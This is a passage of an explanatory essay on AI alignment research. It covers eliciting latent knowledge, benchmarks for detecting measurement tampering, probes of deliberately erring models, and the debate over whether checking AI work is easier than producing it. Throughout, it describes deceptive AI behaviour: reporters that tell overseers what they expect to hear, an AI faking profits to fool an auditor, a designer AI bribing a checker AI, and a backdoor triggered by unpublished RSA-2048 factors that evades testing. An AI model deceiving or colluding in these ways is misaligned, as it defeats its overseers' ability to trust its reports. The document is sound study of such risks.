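The training questions cover only the kinds of event in the first three rows, so both reporters answer them all correctly, just as the two rules both fitted the same labelled smiles. Their answers differ only when the camera is misleading, which is when the owner needs help. If training produces the human simulator, it repeats her own mistaken belief to her, and the search is as likely as before to choose a plan that deceives her.

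*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) points out that a reporter could also get every training question right by reasoning in some way of its own, without imitating a human.

Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 cases, and good fakes fool them in five. The direct translator contradicts those five labels, while the human simulator reproduces them and scores higher. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical chatbot that has learned to give the answers people will believe. When someone asks whether it is now completely honest, it says "Yes", because that is what the questioner is most likely to believe.

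Christiano and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce such mistakes. For example, people could label only the cases they were sure about, while an AI critic pointed out how they might be wrong. But even perfect labels don't rule out the human simulator, so most of their work assumed perfect labels and looked for another way to get the translator.

### Proposals and counterexamples

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" investigates possible solutions through a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker then describes a predictor for which this training could produce a dishonest reporter. The predictor only has to be possible, not likely, and a single failure is enough to reject the proposal.

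The failure must be unambiguous, though, which means the question must concern something concrete, the answer must be plainly wrong, and the model must know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of what a model knows, and didn't expect one until somebody solved the problem. Until then, they wrote, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". So the researchers also had to recognise when a model knew something without being able to specify what knowing meant.

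In their standard test case, the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which, and probabilities for the values of each. The person's net might include a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a separate variable for each point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator would search those points for the diamond and choose the matching value in the person's net.

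Some proposals aim to improve the labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool somebody who is watching, and then label the case truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong. The direct translator gets it right, but so does a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. That second reporter would still miss a weakness that depends on physics no human knows.

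AI assistants could teach the operator more physics. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that amplification and debate would produce honest and capable assistants, but the operator might still not learn everything the predictor had learned. The predictor learns through gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a neural network during training. This may be a far more efficient way to make good predictions than doing science that people can follow. For instance, a program that predicts how a protein folds may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why.

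"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sought a method only slightly more expensive than training the dangerous system, because somebody might build the dangerous one anyway if the safer method cost much more. Within that budget, the predictor could know things that even the best-informed operator didn't, and a reporter that simulated the operator would miss them.

They therefore also considered penalties on the reporter itself. A human simulator must contain a model of how a person thinks, whereas a translator needs only something like a dictionary, so a penalty on complicated reporters might favour the translator. Whether it does depends on the size of the predictor. Suppose it takes a billion numbers to describe how a person thinks, and the dictionary needs a tenth as many numbers as the predictor. The penalty favours the translator if the predictor has a billion numbers, because the dictionary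 then needs only 100 million, but it favours the simulator if the predictor has 100 billion, because the dictionary then needs ten billion.

Christiano and colleagues worked through a more precise version using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They imagined people who live in this world and see only the number of live cells in each large block. These people talk about a few kinds of object, such as one that always moves diagonally. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells in each object, so doubling an object's size doubles what the translator has to store. The rules people use to describe how objects behave grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, simulating people may be simpler than translating for them.

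A penalty on slow reporters seemed more promising. The simulator has to reconstruct a person's view of the whole scene to answer a single question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, looking up the answer could take longer than reasoning like a person. The translator would be faster if what happened in the training cases were very hard to work out from the video but easy to look up in the predictor. An encrypted message wouldn't be a suitable case, because the predictor couldn't decode it either. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" leaves open the possibility that somebody could find such cases, and calls this the most hopeful strategy it has described up to that point.

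"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that use results the predictor reaches late in its calculations. The simulator has to wait for the finished video, which comes last, while the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond. The counterexample is a skilled robber who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once he has rigged the camera, it is certain that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether he will take it. A bad reporter could answer that the diamond is safe at that point, before the translator had enough information to answer.

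Another way to catch a human simulator is to compare its answers across cases. If two robberies are almost identical and it reports only the one that left visible traces, people might suspect that it is telling them what they would have concluded on their own. However, a bad reporter could learn to give answers that pass any check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues thought this objection was "very far from watertight", since keeping a false story consistent across many cases might take more computation than telling the truth.

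### What the judge still has to recognise

The machine would need the vault's standard stated in terms of the predictor's internal variables, which nobody can do, though anyone can state it in English. If the owner knows the facts, she can still judge single cases more easily than she can specify the rule. She can't recognise a good outcome from the picture alone, but the proposal assumes that she could if an honest reporter told her what had happened.

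The reporter would also make it easier to check a plan than to produce one. If it answered honestly, the judge could reject a bad plan by asking one question about the diamond. Without an honest answer, she might have to understand every mechanism the plan uses, which could be as hard as devising it herself.

It is less clear whether people could recognise an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues compared studying the predictor's calculations to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who were simulating it. Once somebody had found the parts of the code that correspond to people and diamonds, the match might be obvious. But they wanted to describe how people would tell the correct match from a wrong one, whatever the predictor was like, rather than rely on people knowing it when they saw it.

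"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also limited the questions that the reporter had to answer. If somebody secretly replaces a chair with an identical one at 7:05, the reporter mustn't claim that nothing has happened to the chair when explaining why it looks the same at 7:06. It doesn't have to explain how the replacement worked, or decide whether a strawberry assembled from atoms counts as a real strawberry.

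Most of what people want from the future is much harder to judge than whether a diamond is in a vault. Christiano and colleagues hoped to leave those judgements to people who would be wiser later. Today's judge would compare possible versions of herself tomorrow and choose the one she most trusted to take over the judging. She might, for example, prefer a version who had eaten to one who had missed a meal. That version would then choose a successor, and so on, until the last judge evaluated the AI's original choice of action. The later judges would exist only in the AI's predictions. This is a form of indirect normativity, but each judge only has to recognise that the next one is safe and trustworthy.

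The AI wouldn't need to predict the last judge's opinions in detail. It could keep people safe, acquire resources for them, and wait for them to decide what they wanted. Small errors in choosing each judge could still add up. The researchers accepted this risk because people already face it without AI, whenever their choices affect who they become.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also raises a concern about changes that no judge would notice. Suppose a woman watches a brilliant marketer's ten-second advert, and five years later she devotes her life to making paperclips. Even if she had checked on herself every day, she might never have seen anything wrong. The reporter wouldn't warn her either, because it answers only questions about events she can understand.

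To detect this, Christiano and colleagues suggested comparing her with the versions of herself who saw other adverts. Nearly all of them would think a life spent on paperclips was bad, which would cast doubt on the one who disagreed. But the most common opinion isn't always the sane one. If most possible mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, the people breathing normal air would be the exception. So the AI would also need to favour conditions like those people are adapted to. The researchers called this their "current best guess" and weren't sure it was workable.

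### Whether to plan for the worst case

Rejecting every proposal that could fail is a very demanding standard. Real neural networks are unlikely to be a single tidy Bayes net, so a counterexample that assumes one may never occur. Christiano and colleagues agreed that real predictors would be messier, but thought they would probably do some reasoning of this kind. They also thought it would be strange if a method worked on realistic predictors but failed on such a simple one.

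Many machine-learning researchers had told the Alignment Research Center that theoretical work on alignment lacked good feedback and had too little connection to real risks. The center's researchers shared many of these concerns, but argued that they could test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to try one in an experiment. They also feared that experiments would come too late. A method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after AI becomes able to, leaving little time to develop another.

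This is a good reason to look for a solution that always works, but it doesn't show that there is one. Christiano put the chance at perhaps 50%. We also can't learn from the counterexamples how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator; that takes experiments.

If Christiano and colleagues had suddenly had to make a powerful AI safe, they would have combined their imperfect methods, training many different reporters and treating a plan as suspect if even one reported tampering. A reporter that simulates people should not report tampering that people wouldn't have reported, so a single warning is worth taking seriously. But this helps only if at least one reporter detects the problem.

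The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later held a contest for new strategies, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. It evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in a first round, while the contest was still open, and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them. Its researchers then began to look for the reasons behind patterns in a model's output, an idea ARC explained with a simple example from the Game of Life. If the camera shows a diamond at 7:05 and again at 7:06, the reason may be that the diamond stayed where it was, or that somebody arranged for the picture to stay the same. A method that could tell these reasons apart inside the predictor would help the owner, even if it couldn't explain how the trick worked.

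### Experiments with tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues turned the vault into an experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They generated short computer programs in which the vault was a list that started with a diamond in it, and a protector and a robber each took several actions. Three measurements then checked how shiny and how hard the vault's contents were, and whether a printed description included the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector's actions fixed the shine measurement and the description in advance, and the robber took the diamond but left a rock of the same hardness, so all three measurements indicated that the diamond was still there.

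The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of real diamonds without labels showing when the measurements were wrong. They had 5,000 simple programs whose measurements were always right, like the cases that people can label with confidence, and 20,000 harder ones. In about 8,000 of the harder programs, all the measurements indicated a diamond and it was there, while in another 2,000 they all indicated a diamond but it was gone.

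They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random real diamond above a random fake one, so guessing would score 0.5. They also built three other sets of tests with the same structure. The third column below gives a similar score for how well the original model could predict whether all the measurements would be positive.

| Test set | How the measurements mislead | Predicting the measurements | Detecting the deception |
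|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is gone but every measurement indicates it | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The AI fakes the profit and fools an auditor | 0.91 | The best method was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | The expected changes appear, but other instructions caused them | 0.75 | The best method beat the simple ones but fell well short of the ceiling |
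| Computer functions | A wrong function passes every test | 0.80 | No method closed much of the gap |

The ceiling was the score of a detector trained on the true answers. For the diamonds, the paper describes the four successful methods as close to this ceiling in one passage and well below it in another.

One example of a misleading function is supposed to add two numbers but just doubles the first. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A correct function would give the same test results, so a detector needs information about what the code does.

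The most successful method on the stories relied on signs of failed tampering. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another doesn't, somebody has probably interfered. Roger and colleagues trained a simple detector to recognise such disagreements from the model's internal activity, then used it on cases where all the measurements agreed. The training requires examples of tampering that falsified some measurements but not others, so they couldn't train the detector on an AI that always falsified them all.

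The stories also provided some evidence against the hope that a reporter trained on easy questions will be honest about hard ones. When the researchers trained simple detectors only on the stories whose measurements they could trust, the detectors scored significantly below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate faked profits as more genuine than real ones. A detector trained on the true answers was nearly perfect, so the model could learn the distinction but didn't learn it from the easy cases.

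The experiments are still some way from the vault problem. The researchers built the deceptions into the data instead of training an AI that might discover its own. In the stories, GPT-4 decided both what the auditor would find and whether the AI had really made the money, so those results depend on GPT-4's judgement. The models used as detectors are also small and now old.

### Reading what a model knows

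Another approach is to look for the answer inside a model instead of training it to report honestly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested this on 12 sets of questions, using models trained to make systematic errors only when the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which estimate whether an answer is true from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, could usually identify the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. The probes worked especially well on activity from the middle layers of the network.

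This is encouraging, because a probe might have picked up only the answer the model was going to give. But the researchers had taught the models when to give wrong answers, and people could check the answers to the questions. Christiano and colleagues were more worried about concepts that don't correspond to any simple pattern inside the predictor. If the translation is complicated enough, a probe or a human researcher could mistake a pattern that represents "people will think the diamond is safe" for one that represents "the diamond is safe".

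More recent work on the internal activity of language models is relevant to this, although it addresses a different question. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the subject by comparing brain activity that people can describe, such as a plan to go shopping, with activity they can't, such as the adjustments that maintain their posture.

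MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains how the researchers looked for a similar division in a language model. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how each piece of internal activity affects the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) notes that the researchers found these concepts in a band of intermediate layers. The probes for the "Bob" models also worked best in the middle layers, but this doesn't show that the two methods detect the same thing.

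If the lens showed that the concept "fake" was active while the model reported that the diamond was safe, the vault's owner would have good reason to investigate. But a model can be ready to mention something without treating it as true. The concept "diamond" might be active because the diamond is there, or because the model predicts that the owner will think it is. The lens would have to distinguish these cases to tell a direct translator from a human simulator. It also misses most of the model's processing, so the owner couldn't conclude that the camera was reliable just because the lens showed nothing suspicious.

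## 2022 onwards: the dispute over whether checking is easier than producing

Amplification, debate and honest reporters are meant to help a person check something she couldn't have produced herself. Some researchers hoped to go further and hand much of alignment research to AI, with people checking the results. In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Several were reasons to think that people couldn't check what such a system produced. Christiano disagreed, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth later argued against Christiano.

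### Plans that work because the AI knows more

Yudkowsky was thinking of what he called a pivotal act, a step drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. People can't take such a step today. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of the list, argues that an AI able to plan one would have to rely on facts people haven't discovered. Someone who doesn't know those facts can't work out everything the plan would do by reading it. An AI whose plan they could fully work out would be much weaker than people in that field, and in Yudkowsky's view too weak to help.

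He compared her to someone in the thirteenth century who receives a correct design for an air conditioner. That person could study every part and still not see why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on laws of physics they don't know.

Someone who built the machine would feel the cold air and know that it worked. But nobody can test a plan that might kill everyone, so people would have to judge it from the design. Wiener had worried about machines that act too fast for people to intervene, whereas here people have time to examine the plan but can't tell what it will do.

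The AI might also be trying to fool her. Yudkowsky pointed out that she couldn't safely check plans even from a human as clever as herself who wanted to deceive her. He didn't think a second AI would solve this. If one system designs tiny machines and another checks the designs, the designer could promise the checker half the universe for its approval. The deal works only if the checker can verify that the designer will keep its promise, so it applies only to systems well beyond human level.

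Yudkowsky thought alignment researchers had a similar problem with their own work. He wrote that the field "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress if it took place", so he expected a billion dollars of extra funding to produce mostly noise. If he is right, AI systems that wrote thousands of alignment proposals would make things worse, because the same researchers would have to pick out the good ones.

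### Christiano's appeal to research and development

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepted much of this. He doubted there was any practical reward function he would be happy to have an arbitrarily intelligent AI maximise as hard as possible, and put more hope in rewards that become smarter along with the AI.

But he called the claim that people couldn't check an AI's contributions "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, checking was "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided. In his view, AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, so people would never have to approve one enormous plan they couldn't follow.

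When a reader asked for five or ten examples from different fields of checking being easier than producing, Christiano replied that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that she couldn't have had herself. It is far easier for physicists to confirm that general relativity explains their observations than it would have been to invent the theory. Someone who can run experiments on a quantum computer can tell whether it works without being able to build one. Checking software is easier than writing it if the checker can use the program and its author explains it clearly and supplies good tests.

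He thought the same was true of philosophy and of ideas about alignment, though he admitted that these fields had less objective evidence and that other people's intuitions differed. These examples matter most to the dispute. An argument that a future AI will be safe can't be tested against observations the way a theory in physics can.

Other readers offered counterexamples, such as Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for 11 years before somebody found the flaw. Wentworth argued that much of expertise is knowing what to ask. Someone who knows nothing about hacking can confirm that a particular hack works, but may not think to ask whether anyone else could understand the code or change it later.

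Several people also asked what happens if the producer wants to deceive the checker. Christiano expected that someone trying as hard as possible to make computer chips that people would judge useful would usually make useful ones, because a convincing fake would be harder to make. That is plausible for a chip that buyers can test for months, but less so for quick judgements. Wen and colleagues later found in their experiment that training for approval made wrong answers more convincing but hardly improved accuracy.

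### An easy program to write and an impossible one to check

Later in 2022, Wentworth criticised the use of P and NP to support the claim that checking is easier than producing. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, it follows only that checking is easier than producing for some of these problems, which leaves open how many real problems are easier to check than to solve.

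He gave an example in which checking is harder than producing. Writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running for ever, is trivial, since one line that prints "hello" will do. But nobody can write a checker that correctly decides, for every program, whether it halts.

Suppose somebody claims to have written a checker that predicts whether any given program will halt. You could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program runs for ever if the checker predicts it will halt, and halts if the checker predicts it will run for ever, so the checker is wrong either way.

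Christiano replied that Wentworth was comparing the work of making one object of your choice with that of judging any object you might be given. He gave the example of a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is easy to make one that is 12 inches tall. To judge a pile that is 6.0000001 inches tall, you would need very precise instruments and perhaps some philosophy about what "tall" means, but you can just ask for a taller pile instead.

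The same goes for programs. Suppose you ask for one that halts and receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. It halts only if one exists. If you can't tell whether one does, you can reject the program and ask for one that obviously halts.

This reply is good when the producer can offer a clearer version. It doesn't help with the plans that worried Yudkowsky, which people can't follow because the plans depend on unfamiliar facts. Christiano himself had pointed out how much people would lose by refusing everything they can't follow.

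### Flaws that nobody reports

Wentworth worried less about doubtful cases than about work that looks clear-cut but isn't. A checker has to judge whatever arrives, including work that somebody has designed to fool them. He thought reviewing a paper seemed easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if the penalty for missing a problem were death.

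Christiano answered that if the penalty for including an error were death, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud was enough for people to delegate work to AI. Whether it is enough depends on how much harm a successful fraud would do. If a single success would kill everyone, a one-in-three chance of discovery is little reassurance, though the same chance might deter a contractor who hopes to be hired again.

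He had a better argument about security. It is very hard to tell whether a large program is secure, because a defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. But, as Leike also argued, confirming a correctly reported flaw is usually easy, and AI systems could do the searching. Christiano asked for an example of a software vulnerability that was really hard to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

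Wentworth said he wouldn't expect to notice such cases if they existed. A vulnerability that is hard to confirm is also hard to recognise as an example, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that such vulnerabilities are rare. He offered jury trials, which he considered wildly unreliable, as indirect evidence. He argued that there must be times when one lawyer points out a real problem in the other's case and an ordinary person can't see that the lawyer is right.

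Christiano suggested ways to test whether checking is easier than producing. Researchers could look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, or ask people to invent such flaws. If a security researcher's explanation of a vulnerability is too hard to follow, she can prove the vulnerability is real by breaking into the system. Christiano had looked at results from a competition in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

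I think Christiano had the better argument about software. Juries are a poor comparison, because they may reach a wrong verdict for lack of evidence even when they understand every argument. However, a successful break-in settles a dispute about security, and no comparable test could settle a dispute about a proposal that might fail only once AI is far more powerful. Obfuscated arguments are also a problem for his method, because neither side can find the flaw to report it.

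A deceptive AI can also benefit from some things being easier to check than to produce. A commenter on Yudkowsky's list pointed out that this means testing can never guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. For instance, a model might behave well until it is shown the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody has published. It could confirm them with one multiplication, but its developers couldn't produce them, so none of their tests would trigger the bad behaviour.

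### Choosing what counts as proof

Another commenter showed that Wentworth's result about halting depends on fixing the form a proof must take. Suppose a method G finds a proof of a statement whenever one exists, and otherwise reports that there is none. Anyone who has G can check the statement by running G and seeing whether it succeeds, without reading a proof. So if people can choose the form of proof, checking a given kind of statement can't be harder than proving it, and for many kinds it may be far easier.

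With halting programs, for example, you could ask the producer to include the number of steps the program takes, then run it for that many steps and see whether it has stopped. This would take almost no time for the program that prints "hello". Without such help, no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

This suggests that people should ask an AI for work in a form that is easy to check. But the proof about G assumes that the checker can run G herself and trust what it does. If G is an AI system that may be deceiving her, running it again gives her no new reason to believe the answer. The theorem is about how much computation checking takes and doesn't address the problem of a judge who knows less than the producer.

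It can also be hard to state what the proof should prove. In a later discussion, Wentworth imagined paying a contractor to write part of an app. Software tools can prove that a program meets a formal description, but somebody has to write the description. Wentworth thought this took at least as much work as writing the program, even for a customer who understood exactly what he wanted. To avoid judging the code, the customer would have to go back to specifying what he wanted from it.

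### One bad plan in a thousand

The dispute is partly about how many candidates the AI searches. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list, one reader argued that AI could help people give better feedback because proofs are easier to check than to write. Yudkowsky replied that if the person checking is flawed, a more powerful search will break the checking. Another commenter explained that you can trust whatever passes a perfect check, however hard you search, but if the check has any gap, a hard enough search will find bad candidates that pass.

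Suppose an AI considers 1,000,000 plans, of which 100 are good. A judge approves every good plan and one in every 1,000 bad ones. She therefore approves the 100 good plans and about 1,000 bad ones, so about 9% of the plans she approves are good. The table shows how this share changes with the mix of plans and the quality of the judge.

| Good plans in 1,000,000 | Bad plans the judge approves | Bad plans approved | Share of approved plans that are good |
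|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 99% |

The judge in the last row is no better than the judge in the first, but she can rely on her verdicts because a tenth of the plans that reach her are good. Someone who reviews the work of honest and competent colleagues is in roughly the same position, which may explain why Christiano's experience of research seemed so reassuring. His colleagues' mistakes were mostly accidents, and they weren't searching through a million papers for the one most likely to impress him.

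Two judges who each approve one bad plan in 1,000 could together reach the third row's rate of one in 1,000,000, but only if their mistakes are independent.

In another discussion, critics of the plan to automate alignment research made a more extreme version of this argument. They supposed that, of all possible documents of 10,000 binary digits, perhaps 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. A system that chose at random among the promising ones would almost never choose a correct one. One participant guessed that the number of convincing proposals would fall as reviewers spent longer on them, from 2^250 after a day's thought to 2^150 after five years. Even after five years, only about one in a quadrillion of the convincing proposals would be correct.

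These numbers are invented. A defender of the plan objected that the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to proposals by people. If it were right, anyone who tried to write something that looked like good alignment work would almost always produce something persuasive but wrong. The argument would also hold unless the reviewers were nearly perfect. He thought it much more informative to consider what happens when people delegate work to someone clever who doesn't care about them.

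One answer was that a human researcher can watch her own reasoning and try to make it track the truth, so even before review her proposals are more likely to be correct than ones picked at random from all convincing documents. That seems right, but it shifts the question from whether people can check an AI's proposals to whether the AI is trying to write correct ones. An imperfect judge may be good enough if the AI is trying to be correct, but the judge needs to be extraordinarily good if it is only trying to be convincing.

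Leike, who had argued that checking is generally easier than producing, distinguished a strong version of the claim from a weak one. In the strong version, unaided people can reject every bad alignment proposal. He thought this was unlikely to be true, though he wasn't certain it would fail for the first AI systems able to do useful alignment research. He was more optimistic about the weak version, in which people have AI assistants to point out flaws.

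### Wentworth's refrigerator

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guessed that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, and that this one belief explained most of their disagreements. Wentworth thought Christiano was "completely out to lunch" on this point.

He expected that if he chose a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would find a fault he hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to correct faults that buyers don't notice. He expected alignment research by AI to have hidden faults for the same reason. Amplification, in which assistants delegate to more assistants, would repeat the problem at every level.

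A commenter replied that she could tell whether a chair was comfortable, or whether a water bottle leaked, without being able to make either. Wentworth said that desks had often seemed fine to him until his neck began to hurt, and that even then it took him some effort to work out why. He argued that products usually do well on whatever buyers can check, but that buyers can rarely check everything that matters to them.

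A single hidden fault might be enough to make an AI system dangerous. Wentworth listed three things people would need to know but might be unable to check: whether a system is strategically deceiving them, whether it builds another AI, and whether it applies concepts such as "human" and "dead" to new cases the way people would.

Other commenters thought he had misunderstood the claim. Christiano had said that checking was easier than producing, not that it was easy. One said that hidden faults in his refrigerator mattered only if it would be easier to build a better one from scratch than to notice them. Another reported that Christiano finds hiring difficult because it is hard to tell whether somebody is good at their job.

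The two sides were partly answering different questions. One was whether checking is easier than producing, which is enough to know when you are deciding whether to buy a refrigerator or build one. The other was how often checking misses a fault, which you need to know if a missed fault would be fatal, however much harder building would have been.

One commenter also doubted that the answer mattered much to whether AI should do alignment research. Suppose AI systems become twice as capable as people, and somebody then has to align systems four times as capable. If people have failed to align the first systems, further research by people alone probably won't save them. If they have succeeded, they will do better with the systems' help. This argument depends on AI improving gradually enough for people to have useful systems before they face dangerous ones. People would also need a way to tell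 whether they had aligned the first systems.

When asked whether he still believed that P and NP differ, Wentworth put the chance that they are the same at 10–15%, but said that most real problems aren't in NP at all. For example, finding the refrigerator that is best according to a shopper's long-term values would be in NP only if a program could check whether a particular refrigerator was the best. Wentworth said he couldn't write such a program for himself, even if it could contain a perfect simulation of him, because neither what he says nor what he buys matches his long-term values. If an AI gave him a proof that one refrigerator was best, he wouldn't know whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct.

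Another reader pointed out that this has nothing to do with how much computation checking takes. Complexity theory deals with precisely stated problems, including ones that would take impossibly long to solve, but nobody has stated the refrigerator problem precisely. If the shopper could write a function that scored every refrigerator, he could easily calculate all the scores and pick the highest, as FlatFinder did with flats.

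That reply is correct, and it explains why the refrigerator is a poor example of checking being harder than producing. The shopper's difficulty is specifying what he wants. Christiano and Hibbard had both accepted that people can't do this, but hoped they could still recognise a good outcome. Wentworth's more serious challenge is that the shopper may not be able to recognise one either, because he could use the refrigerator for years without discovering what was wrong with it.

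In another of his examples, 100 people each build one part of a product that works only if every part does. When the product fails, everyone can recognise the bad outcome, but the person who made one small connector can't tell whether he did his job properly. The same thing could happen when people divide a large project among AI assistants.

A software developer in the discussion thought whether checking was easier than producing depended on the size of the piece of work. When a colleague wrote the next step of something she had half finished, she found it hard to follow and would rather have written it herself. She could review a finished feature much faster than she could build it. But to judge whether it was the right feature to build, she needed to know the plan for the whole project, and she might not know whether it was until customers had used it for a few months.

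### Verifier's law

By 2025, AI developers had a practical reason to care about which work is easy to check. Wei proposed what he called verifier's law, according to which AI becomes easier to train for a task as the task becomes easier to verify. He predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The law applies best to tasks that meet five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
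- Checking a solution takes only a few seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's evidence was that most of the tests researchers had proposed for AI were easy to verify and that AI had so far solved them. He also observed that tests failing any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because it means the tests researchers use are selected for being easy to check. Wentworth had made a similar complaint about the everyday examples that supported Christiano, since people tend to delegate work they know how to check.

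The law is mostly about checking against a written standard. An answer key or a set of tests can meet all five conditions, but human review of alignment proposals meets hardly any of them. Researchers don't agree on which proposals are good, and judging one may take weeks. A reward model can imitate a person's verdicts quickly and in large numbers, but the verdicts may still be wrong. If Wei is right, AI should improve fastest at work with a reliable written standard, and more slowly at the work that Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

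Wei also argued that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. For example, reading through a program for mistakes is tedious, but once someone has written thorough tests, a computer can check many programs quickly.

How much this helps depends on how much work the preparation takes. In the discussion about automating alignment research, one participant thought it obvious that recognising a good encryption method is easier than inventing one. Someone replied that before people could judge whether AES, a widely used method, was secure, they had to learn about many kinds of attack. He guessed that designing AES might have taken only a tenth as much effort as learning how to judge it, and added that nobody has yet proved it secure. If people knew exactly how to recognise a secure method, he thought, finding one would be trivial by comparison. On this view, recognising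 a good method looks easy only because others have already learned what to look for, and in alignment nobody has finished that work.

### When models check other models

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how well language models check answers without access to the researchers' answer key. They used 15 models, most of them fairly small and all now old, and 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model answered every problem 64 times. Each then judged samples of the answers, including its own, by reasoning about each one and calling it correct or incorrect.

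Checking involved more than one skill. Models were more likely to accept correct answers on easier problems, but they weren't consistently better at rejecting wrong ones. Whether they rejected a wrong answer depended most on which model had written it, and errors by strong models were substantially harder to detect than errors by weak ones. This happened without the deliberate deception that Yudkowsky feared, since nobody had trained the strong models to deceive the checkers.

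Models that were better at solving problems were generally also better at checking answers, especially on problems of medium difficulty. But on some problems, a strong checker was hardly more useful than a weak one. These results count against the hope that judges can easily check work far beyond their own ability, although the checkers were models without critics to help them.

The study tests judgement more directly than Wei's examples do, because the models had no written standard to apply. But every problem had a definite answer, and Zhou and colleagues expect their findings to extend only to fields where people can reliably define and check what is correct. The findings don't show how well anyone can judge an alignment proposal.

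The results also show why a checker can add less when the producer is better. In an invented example, a weak model gets 40 answers out of 100 right, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. She accepts 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so checking raises accuracy from 40% to 75%. A stronger model gets 70 right, but its mistakes are so plausible that she accepts 60% of them, while still accepting 90% of its right answers. She accepts 63 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so checking raises accuracy only from 70% to 78%. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. With one checker, three-quarters of the gap in accuracy between a smaller and a larger version of Google's Gemma 2 disappeared.

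## 2023 onwards: language models that can judge outcomes

Language models can judge more than answers to mathematics problems. If you describe the burning building from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay to a modern chatbot and ask whether an explosion that throws your mother clear is a good rescue, it will answer no and explain why. It can do this without being given a rule about explosions because it learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, much of it about what people want and what appals them.

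Designers could now use a language model's judgement in place of a written goal. The Outcome Pump, the essay's imaginary wish-granting device, scored futures by the mother's distance from the building. A pump built around a language model could instead have the model rate a description of each future, and use that rating as the score. Hibbard and Christiano had wanted machines to learn from people's verdicts on particular cases, and language models could give passable verdicts even on cases that nobody had labelled.

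### What Barnett claimed

In October 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, should conclude that alignment was somewhat easier than they had thought. He agreed that Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger had never thought the obstacle was getting an AI to understand human values, and that they had always seen a further difficulty in making it care about those values. Many readers took him to mean that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values, a reading he explicitly rejected.

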